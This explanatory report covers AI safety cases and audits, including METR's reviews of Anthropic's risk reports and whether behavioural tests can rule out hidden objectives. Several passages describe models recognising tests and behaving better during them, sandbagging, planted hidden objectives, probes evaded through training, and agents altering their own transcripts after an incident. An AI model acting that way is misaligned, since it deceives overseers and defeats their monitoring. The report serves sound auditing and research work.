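Feakins and colleagues mainly object that Clymer and colleagues concentrated on the decision to deploy, so their evidence comes mostly from tests of a finished model. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they don't crash in tests.

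They also find fault with particular arguments. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. They also question the focus on catastrophes, asking whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. A developer who waits until then may ignore smaller failures with the same cause.

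Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on one point. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave had meant them to replace safety cases. Neither fact shows that an opposing report is useless. OpenAI's dissenting report serves much the same purpose as a risk case, and it addresses the danger Haddon-Cave described, that authors reason towards a conclusion they have already written down.

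#### Their worked case

Feakins and colleagues use a GSN chart to show the safety case they would prefer. Its top goal is that the frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that are two hazardous events: the model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it is deceptively aligned, meaning that it appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and every branch ends in evidence.

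They work through the weapons hazard in more detail:

1. The model learns dangerous facts from its training data. The developer cannot remove them all because there is too much data.
2. The developer trains the model on human feedback so that it refuses dangerous requests, but this is imperfect.
3. The developer also trains it to reason about safety rules before it answers, which reduces the remaining risk.
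4. A named risk owner decides whether to accept what is left. This includes side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more because of the human feedback.

The last step gives an auditor a signed explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable, which lists of safeguards often lack. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing other aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Under the method Feakins and colleagues describe, someone has to sign such an explanation for the remaining 1%. If that rate carried over to a million sessions, there would be up to 10,000 cases of scheming.

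In British practice, the risk owner is expected to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop once a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues propose this standard for existential risks, whose severity is effectively infinite, so that even a tiny probability makes the calculated risk infinite. The standard doesn't fully solve this problem, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so someone still has to decide what probability is low enough.

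The worked case covers only two hazards, and its top goal is limited to catastrophes, the same narrow focus that its creators criticise. Its evidence comes from published research on various models, so the case illustrates the structure but could not support a claim about any one model.

OpenAI's guidelines partly address the criticism about timing. They require documents during training and, in the November account, through internal and external use. But they start at reinforcement learning, after the developer has chosen the model's design and most of its data. In 卜's account, the guidelines are also organised by safeguard, whereas the York chart starts from hazards. A developer could describe its alignment training, containment and monitoring thoroughly and still overlook a hazard that none of them controls. An auditor could check for this by asking OpenAI for a hazard log and tracing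 each entry to the safeguard meant to control it.

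## METR's review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has outsiders review its safety arguments and publish their opinions, whereas OpenAI's dissenting reports come from its own staff. The main reviewer is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. Since October 2025, METR has published several reviews, some of which use evidence Anthropic has kept from the public.

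### What a risk report claims

Anthropic's risk reports are its nearest equivalent to a safety case. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, about the models in use in summer 2025. They concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of these models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report was practice for obligations that Anthropic might later face under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable.

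Later reports cover more kinds of catastrophe. The February 2026 report runs to over 100 pages, and its appendices describe some of what Anthropic relies on: the models' limited ability to reason without writing the reasoning down, automatic monitoring of how employees use Claude Code, checks on proposed changes to the company's code, and security for the models' weights. In the 2024 proposal's terms for safety cases, the first is an inability argument and most of the others are control arguments. Anthropic also tests its models for misbehaviour in what it calls an alignment assessment, which supports an argument from trustworthiness.

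The August 2026 report describes the situation on 15 July and goes through each type of risk in turn. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it covers how harm could occur, the models concerned, their capabilities and behaviour, and the existing safeguards, then gives an overall level of risk.

Anthropic expresses the overall risk level in phrases such as "very low", which are hard to audit. In August, it raised its rating for misalignment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, but said its own arguments "likely still support" the old rating of "very low". If "very low" meant less than one chance in 1,000 a year, a reviewer could at least dispute whether the evidence supports that figure.

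Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review the August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. A model can read much more of this material than a visiting team, but its opinion is poor evidence about whether Claude models are misaligned.

### What METR accepted and what it disputed

METR has usually agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, but has often found fault with the argument for it.

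| Review | Subject | What METR saw | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage | Drafts with and without redactions, and further evidence on request | Agreed on the risk, with doubts about parts of the argument |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | Agreed on the risk, but found several supporting claims weak |
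| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February report | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review, and answers to over two dozen questions | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | The private version and extensive internal data | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

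For the pilot, METR (2025) questioned Anthropic in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. Anthropic said the exercise, which included an internal review, led it to substantially change its account of how a model could cause harm.

The review of the Opus 4.6 report contains the most detailed criticism. METR (2026) doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended that Anthropic look more closely at whether the model recognises tests and whether it can disguise bad intentions in its written reasoning.

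METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident, though, if Opus 4.6 had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. A company has no such evidence when it decides whether to release a model, so a review at that stage would have had to rely more on the assessment that METR considered weak.

Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report after METR had received it. METR reviewed both versions and recommends starting with its review of the original. Publishing both reviews is good practice, because a reviewer who helps repair an argument and then publishes only an opinion of the repaired version hides how weak the original was. METR did the same in May, when it published its original review of the February report alongside an *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes.

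The February report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) considered weak evidence. Later informal polls, in October 2026, suggest why. Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that development of the company's models had sped up by a factor of about two. Both estimates could be right, since a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

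### A threshold at a factor of two

Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. First, overall progress in capabilities must be twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, or Anthropic must expect it to become so. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

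In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The result was too close to two for an auditor to check this claim, although it looks checkable. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version with the private one, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic also thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

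METR then made its own estimate, using a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
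| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval in the first row reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models to include. The second row shows that the choice of method matters at least as much. The earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025, may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the increase. After also considering other evidence, most of the METR team settled on a factor of about two, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

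The second condition is also ambiguous, because it could require AI to produce the whole doubling or only to be its main cause. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic would then have reached the threshold if AI only has to be the main cause, but not if AI has to produce the whole doubling.

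Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed it. An auditor could not settle this by collecting more of the same data. Anthropic would first have to specify the score, the comparison period and how to treat close results, preferably before the next measurement.

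### Employee-like access

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. It had promised this in September, when it also signed a White House accord on outside evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about risk is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so evaluators should see it and share their reasoned conclusions. Evaluators need expertise and should not hold equity in the company.

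EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company computers and office space, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only of information in categories set beforehand, but it decides what belongs in those categories. METR can say publicly when it disagrees with a redaction.

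METR received much less from Anthropic in earlier work. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, mostly with black-box access and a little extra information from Anthropic. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied on past trends as well as the tests. Internal data on how quickly Anthropic's research was advancing would have helped more than a few dozen more tasks.

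Two sets of reviews appeared soon after the October announcement, but neither shows how the new terms work in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

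The reviews of 5 November drew on a much deeper investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, computing use, staff numbers and records of AI use. However, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not only information in set categories. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

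Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks. SecureBio has reviewed the treatment of biological risk in a recent Anthropic risk report, and describes a review in which the assessor sees all the non-public data behind the company's conclusion and gets answers to follow-up questions. Such access is especially useful for biological risk because a public report cannot include the details of weapon-making tests. But a review of one report does not cover the next model, and Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the non-public evidence when it assessed the chemical and biological risks of Claude Mythos 5.1.

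### AI Assurance Levels

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed a scale for comparing such arrangements in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). The scale's four AI Assurance Levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification, which a dishonest company could not easily defeat.

At level 1, auditors have limited access and must trust much of what the company tells them. They can find weak arguments and failures that show up in tests. Level 2 gives them more time and internal information, so they can check the company's statements against its records and look at how it makes decisions. Level 3 audits last longer and rely even less on the company's word, which makes selective disclosure harder to hide. Level 4 audits should be able to detect deliberate deception, and would be strong enough for rival states to rely on in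 a treaty. Independence matters at every level, because greater access doesn't help much if auditors are afraid to report what they find.

METR's earlier reviews fit level 1, since METR worked mostly from Anthropic's own documents and answers. The October arrangement fits level 2 because METR can look for records itself, instead of waiting for Anthropic to select them, and can talk to the people who produced them. If the team stays for years, the arrangement will also have some of the continuity of level 3.

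METR's review does not yet reach level 3, judging by the autumn assessment. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, and it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also worked from records and interviews without asking to try the unreleased models. Someone at Anthropic who wanted to hide a training run could have kept it out of the records METR saw.

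### Is the audited model the deployed one?

A review covers one model at one time, but a customer who sends Claude a question cannot see which weights produce the answer. Since the review, Anthropic may have retrained the model, compressed it to save computing power, or changed the instructions it receives with every request. The software around the model also affects how well it performs. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, pointed out in October that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

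It would help if METR published a cryptographic hash of the weights it examined. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing a single number in the file produces a different string. Customers could not check the hash, because they never receive the weights, but an evaluator inside the company could calculate the hash of the weights on the servers that answer customers and compare the two. Some processors can also sign a statement of which software and data they have loaded. The instructions and surrounding software would need their own hashes.

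From outside, a customer can only compare behaviour. Suppose the audited model picks option A on some question 70% of the time, and the deployed model picks it 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 350

answers from each model. With many different questions, a tester could detect most ordinary retraining. But two models that differ only in their response to a rare phrase would pass the test unless someone happened to use that phrase. The tester also needs reference answers from the audited model, which has to come from someone with access to it.

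Outsiders cannot test unreleased models, even though Anthropic's staff may use them every day. For these models, METR relied on internal dates, such as the day a model became available to most employees. METR's November review also lagged by 16 weeks, because it concerned models from 15 July. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, that lag is equivalent to more than seven months of progress at the old rate.

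Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argues in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (August 2026) for test records that the public can replay. A useful record would contain the prompts, the settings, a hash of the model, every output and the scoring rules. Anyone could then recalculate the results, and anyone with access to the model could rerun the test.

A replay will rarely match the original exactly, because language models choose their words partly at random. If a company reports 12 failures in 1,000 trials and a replay produces 20, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it produces 60, either the original result was wrong or something has changed. Replays would catch miscounted results, faulty scoring and models that no longer behave as they did. If the company has to register each test before running it, replays would also make it harder to leave out bad results.

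Replaying a test would not prove that the test covers the hazards that matter, or that the model behaves the same way outside testing. Publishing tests also has drawbacks. A developer can train a model on published prompts, deliberately or by accident, and nobody should publish tests that would help someone make a weapon. A reviewer such as SecureBio would need to replay those privately. A replay shows something about the deployed model only if somebody has checked that the deployed model's hash matches the one in the record.

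### Can METR hold Anthropic to account?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too close to the company, too small, and present only for as long as Anthropic allows. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties could not legally audit a client. During the autumn assessment, one member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

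METR's finances are less of a concern than the small scale of its assessment. METR used free access to the models but took no payment from Anthropic for the work, and it reported commitments of about $71 million from funders in the six months to August. Two and a half people worked on the assessment for 11 weeks. That is about half a year's work for one person, which is very little for examining how a whole company does research.

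The published reviews are the best evidence of METR's independence. In May, METR found that a risk report did not support its conclusion, and in November it disputed Anthropic's statement about a threshold in its own policy. A reviewer that only wanted to keep its access would have avoided both criticisms. But METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and the public cannot know whether it has softened or dropped other criticisms to protect that access.

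Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Bank examiners have legal powers and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR has only what Anthropic grants it. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would answer Gyges's objection better than anything METR can do on its own.

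Redactions are harder to resolve. Anthropic's reason for them is credible, since details of how it speeds up research would help competitors do the same, which could bring more capable models sooner. Attackers can also steal secrets from evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR can at least tell readers which conclusions depend on redacted evidence.

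But readers then have to trust METR's judgement. The chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted text but conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Commercial secrecy is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to let only one evaluator assess it. A second team, bound by the same confidentiality, could read the same evidence and publish whether it reached the same conclusion. It could also judge whether each redaction belonged in the agreed categories, which Anthropic now decides itself.

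A second team would still need a precise claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. The dispute over the factor of two supports her first point. METR had Anthropic's internal data and help from the company's researchers, but it could not say for certain whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, partly because the policy allowed more than one way of measuring it.

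## Claims that a model has no hidden objectives

The claim that a model has no hidden objective means that the model is not pursuing a goal it conceals from its developers. This meaning is fairly clear, unlike that of Anthropic's research threshold, but the claim is hard to verify because most of the evidence comes from the model's own behaviour.

Developers already make absence claims, meaning claims that a system lacks some property. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" among its eight main claims about misalignment.

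### Two models with the same record

Seth and Sankarapu argued in May 2026 that behavioural tests cannot verify the absence of a hidden objective, however carefully someone designs them. The argument has four steps:

1. A test records what a model does under test conditions.
2. A model with a hidden objective may conceal it under those conditions by behaving as a model without one would.
3. The two models then leave the same record.
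4. An auditor who has only the record cannot tell which of the two models produced it.

More tests of the same kind make the record longer, but the two models' results still match. The argument assumes only that the auditor cannot rule out concealment, not that concealment is common.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a mathematical version. A model's behaviour is a set of probabilities

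π(a | h, z)

where a is an action, h is the conversation so far, and z is any clue about whether this is a test. Suppose two models have the same probabilities whenever z suggests a test, and different ones otherwise. Any test that gives the clue will then produce the same distribution of results for both, so no way of analysing the results can separate them. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to behave like this. It complied fully when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and behaved differently on equivalent prompts without the signal. The experiment shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

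The proof applies only if the tests contain a clue that they are tests and the model responds to it. A test that the model cannot distinguish from real work could still expose a difference. Santos-Grueiro also accepts that tests can find particular failures and show how well a model complies under the conditions tested.

### What a pass is worth

Few models would conceal an objective perfectly, so a pass usually tells the auditor something. Bayes' rule shows how much, and the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the auditor starts with a 5% probability that a model has a hidden objective. A model with one passes the tests 80% of the time, and a model without one passes 99% of the time. After a pass, the probability is

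(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.041

The pass has lowered it only from 5% to about 4.1%. Now suppose the auditor has a check that catches 95% of models with a hidden objective and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. A pass then gives

(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%.

| Check | Share of hidden objectives caught | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
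|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | 20% | 4.1% | 51% |
| Stronger check | 95% | 0.3% | 83% |

The weaker tests are still worth running because a failure would raise the probability from 5% to about 51% (last column), which is reason enough to delay a release.

Repeating the tests helps only if the results are independent. Ten independent passes would lower the probability to about 0.6%. But a model that passes the first round because it recognises tests will probably pass the other nine for the same reason, so the probability would stay close to 4.1%.

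The 5% is the weakest number in the calculation, since nobody knows how often training produces hidden objectives. If it were 1%, a pass on the behavioural tests would lower it to 0.8%, so the starting figure matters far more than the tests. Anthropic's report gives four arguments for its claim that its models have no hidden objectives, and only one relies on the alignment assessment. The other three are in effect arguments for a low starting figure. They rely on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, and the way Anthropic trained these particular models. An auditor can check the training records behind the last of these, but has to judge how far experience with earlier models applies to a more capable one.

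### Do models recognise tests?

Most of today's models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. It scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family, the newest model did best.

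The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer Anthropic's latest model, so current models may well do better. The study measured only an ability, so it doesn't show how often a model considers the question without prompting or whether it acts on the answer.

Developers often look for signs that a model recognises tests by counting how often it remarks that it is in one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate of such remarks in safety tests with the rate in real use. For Beam, a language model, the two rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. A much higher rate in the tests would have suggested that the tests looked artificial. But as the report acknowledges, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

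Readings of models' internals support this caution. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the activations of each of the six public-weight models it covers. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the classifier may have picked up a difference in style that the model doesn't connect with being tested. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an opinion on a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

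The argument becomes a practical problem if models behave differently when they recognise a test, and some evidence suggests they do. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), models that reason about being in a test take fewer covert actions in tests for scheming, and removing that reasoning can make covert actions more frequent. Feakins and colleagues cite a reduction in scheming achieved by OpenAI and Apollo Research, but the rates were measured in tests, so part of the reduction may be due to models recognising the tests.

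### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu use the term "fragile assurance" for safety claims that look better supported than they are. A claim, even a true one, is fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind for the claim. Suppose a company publishes a test that anyone can rerun, and cites the result as proof that its model has no hidden objective. The claim is still fragile because the result doesn't establish it.

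Their second term, the "audit gap", is the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a law accepts and the access independent evaluators can actually get. They measure both on a five-level scale: outputs only, documents, partial access to a model's internals, full access to weights and training data, and access by state officials with legal powers.

The inventory records what each of 21 laws and frameworks explicitly requires, what it assumes about the model, what evidence it accepts and what access that evidence needs. It then gives each one a colour.

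| Colour | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Green and amber | Evaluators can routinely check some of the claims | 1 (AI Verify) |
| Amber | Evaluators could check the claims in part, with special access | 16 |
| Red | The claims need access that evaluators do not have at scale | 3 |
| None | A United Nations resolution that they did not code | 1 |

The red entries are California's SB 53, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, and a group of articles in the EU AI Act that includes Article 14.

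This coding is rough. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text. They gave SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act the same access code but different colours. They coded SB 53 red because they think a developer could not write a meaningful risk report without knowing, among other things, that its model has no hidden objective. This is their inference, since the duties they list for SB 53 are to publish the report and disclose incidents. They also concede that many of these instruments may deliberately ask for sound procedures instead of proof.

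The inventory is therefore weak evidence that laws demand absence claims. The argument about tests still holds, because developers make such claims whether or not laws demand them. The standard for what evaluators can get is also becoming dated, because it describes what four organisations, including METR, routinely received in 2024 and 2025, before METR staff began working inside Anthropic.

Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for claims about bias, robustness to stated disturbances, and whether a model has some capability. The last is the easiest to prove, since a single success shows that the model has the capability.

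Supporters of safety cases reply that aviation and medicine also rely on tests and accept some remaining risk. Seth and Sankarapu answer that failures in those fields are better understood, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions a product can meet. A more direct difference is that an AI model may behave better because it recognises a test. An aircraft engine can't do this, so its results at least show how it performs under the conditions tested.

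### Claiming inability instead

A developer can avoid part of the problem with an inability argument, which doesn't depend on the model's aims. A model has to reason through a long covert plan to carry it out, and current models do much of their reasoning in text that a monitor can read. Anthropic's report claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. An auditor could test part of this claim by giving a model hard problems without letting it write down any reasoning.

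The claim that a model cannot covertly pursue a hidden objective is better to audit than the claim that it has none, because an auditor can look for a success that would disprove the first claim. But a model that recognises the test could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

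An inability claim that was true of earlier models can also be false of a newer one. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who accepted the claim for the models in the August report would have to test it again for Claude Mythos 5.2.

Some developers try to remove a dangerous capability by training a model to forget the knowledge it depends on. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget facts useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Such a model can fail every question on a test and still have the facts in its weights, so an auditor should not treat a low score as proof that the knowledge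 is gone.

A developer can also argue from control, relying on the safeguards around the model. Seth and Sankarapu correctly object that this provides no evidence about the model's aims, but the top claim of a safety case is that the system is acceptably safe. If outsiders have tried hard to defeat the safeguards and failed, a developer may not need to prove anything about the model's aims.

### Evidence from real use

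If a model behaves well only in tests, its bad behaviour should eventually show up in use. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned on full exhaust cleaning only during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. In its review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR gave weight to evidence from use.

A model's record in use is strong evidence against hidden objectives that it acts on often. By the 3/n rule, the record is much weaker evidence against objectives that it acts on rarely, and someone would have to check every session. Even a very long clean record is useful only if the sessions resemble the ones that matter. A model that waits for a chance to influence its successor's training could behave perfectly in millions of ordinary conversations.

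The records may be unreliable. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, which relied on about 1,300 transcripts of what OpenAI's agents did and wrote. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations it found were all small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. The investigators also could not query the main model afterwards. Auditors therefore have good reason to ask for logs that the model cannot reach, such as network records kept on a separate system.

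Most of this evidence arrives only after release. If the release is gradual, evidence from a small group of users can inform the decision on whether to release the model to a larger group.

### Looking inside the model

Internal evidence could in principle distinguish two models that behave identically, because their computations would differ somewhere. In the best-known trial of this idea, a 2025 auditing game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a language model, and teams who did not know what it was tried to find it. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. The teams with these tools could examine the model's weights and activations, and also had sets of examples.

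The result is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because the weaker team also lacked the data. A team that can search the training data may find traces of a planted objective without reading any activations. An outside auditor of a deployed model usually has access to neither the training data nor the activations.

A catch rate measured on planted objectives may also not hold for objectives that arise by themselves. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools. Its success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it, and further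 training against confessing made auditing harder still. Nobody knows which kind of planted objective a naturally occurring one would resemble. If the stronger check in the earlier calculation caught only 50% of real hidden objectives instead of 95%, a pass would lower the probability of a hidden objective to 2.6%, not 0.3%.

Seth and Sankarapu cite *AuditBench* as evidence that mechanistic methods are becoming practical. But the most effective tools in that study tested behaviour, using other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Better behavioural tests may therefore find more hidden objectives than Seth and Sankarapu suggest, though they can't prove that a model has none.

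#### Probes for deception

A linear probe is one of the simplest tools for reading a model's internals. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, so that deceptive responses get a high score s and honest ones a low score. They set a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. Seth and Sankarapu report a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues in which such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones.

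These rates are similar to those of the stronger check in the calculation, but they measure how well the probes classified single responses, whereas the absence claim concerns a whole model. A model with a hidden objective may give thousands of honest answers before it has any reason to deceive, and a perfect probe would flag none of them. The researchers also knew which responses were deceptive. An auditor of a deployed model has no confirmed examples of it acting on a hidden objective, so nobody can measure the probe's catch rate on such responses.

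Training can also make a probe unreliable. If a developer penalises a model whenever the probe flags deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe misses. An auditor should therefore ask whether anyone used the probe, or something similar, during training. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed probes to detect misuse by customers, but, as *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* points out, these don't address this problem.

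#### Turning activations into text

Some newer tools don't need labelled examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one language model to describe a target model's activations in words, and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the information in the activations.

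Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate trial on a deliberately misaligned model, AI auditors with the method did better than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data. This would help outside auditors, who seldom have that data. But the method's training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, so a description can be plausible but wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods, and an auditor should do the same.

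#### Is internal evidence good enough?

Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability cannot yet close the audit gap. They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supports a claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that meets a minimum score set by someone other than the developer
- an experiment that alters particular activations and changes the behaviour as predicted
- a comparison showing that the relevant mechanism appeared during safety training

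An outside verifier would repeat all three on secure hardware and publish the result even if they failed. Agreement between different methods would be more convincing than any one of them, and harder for a developer to fake. But the pilot covers only claims that a verifier can decide using a set of test cases, such as whether a model reliably refuses to help make a biological weapon. Nobody has such a set for hidden objectives in general, so the pilot would not settle the hardest claim, that a model has none. Seth and Sankarapu also think that the full set of checks isn't feasible for the largest models.

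Researchers at the companies have lowered their ambitions too. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team explained that it had turned from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey says one reason is the need for better monitoring, because written reasoning may reveal less and less of what models are thinking. Anthropic already runs monitors that use readings of models' internals, but the team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

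A developer can still use these tools to search for hidden objectives, and an auditor should take anything they find seriously. But a safety case that relied on them alone to show that a model has no hidden objectives would place more trust in them than the people who built them do. Anthropic's August report doesn't rely on them alone. It also considers what would happen if a model were pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing, and rates it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe in that case.

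## Accountability and the laws that require outside audits

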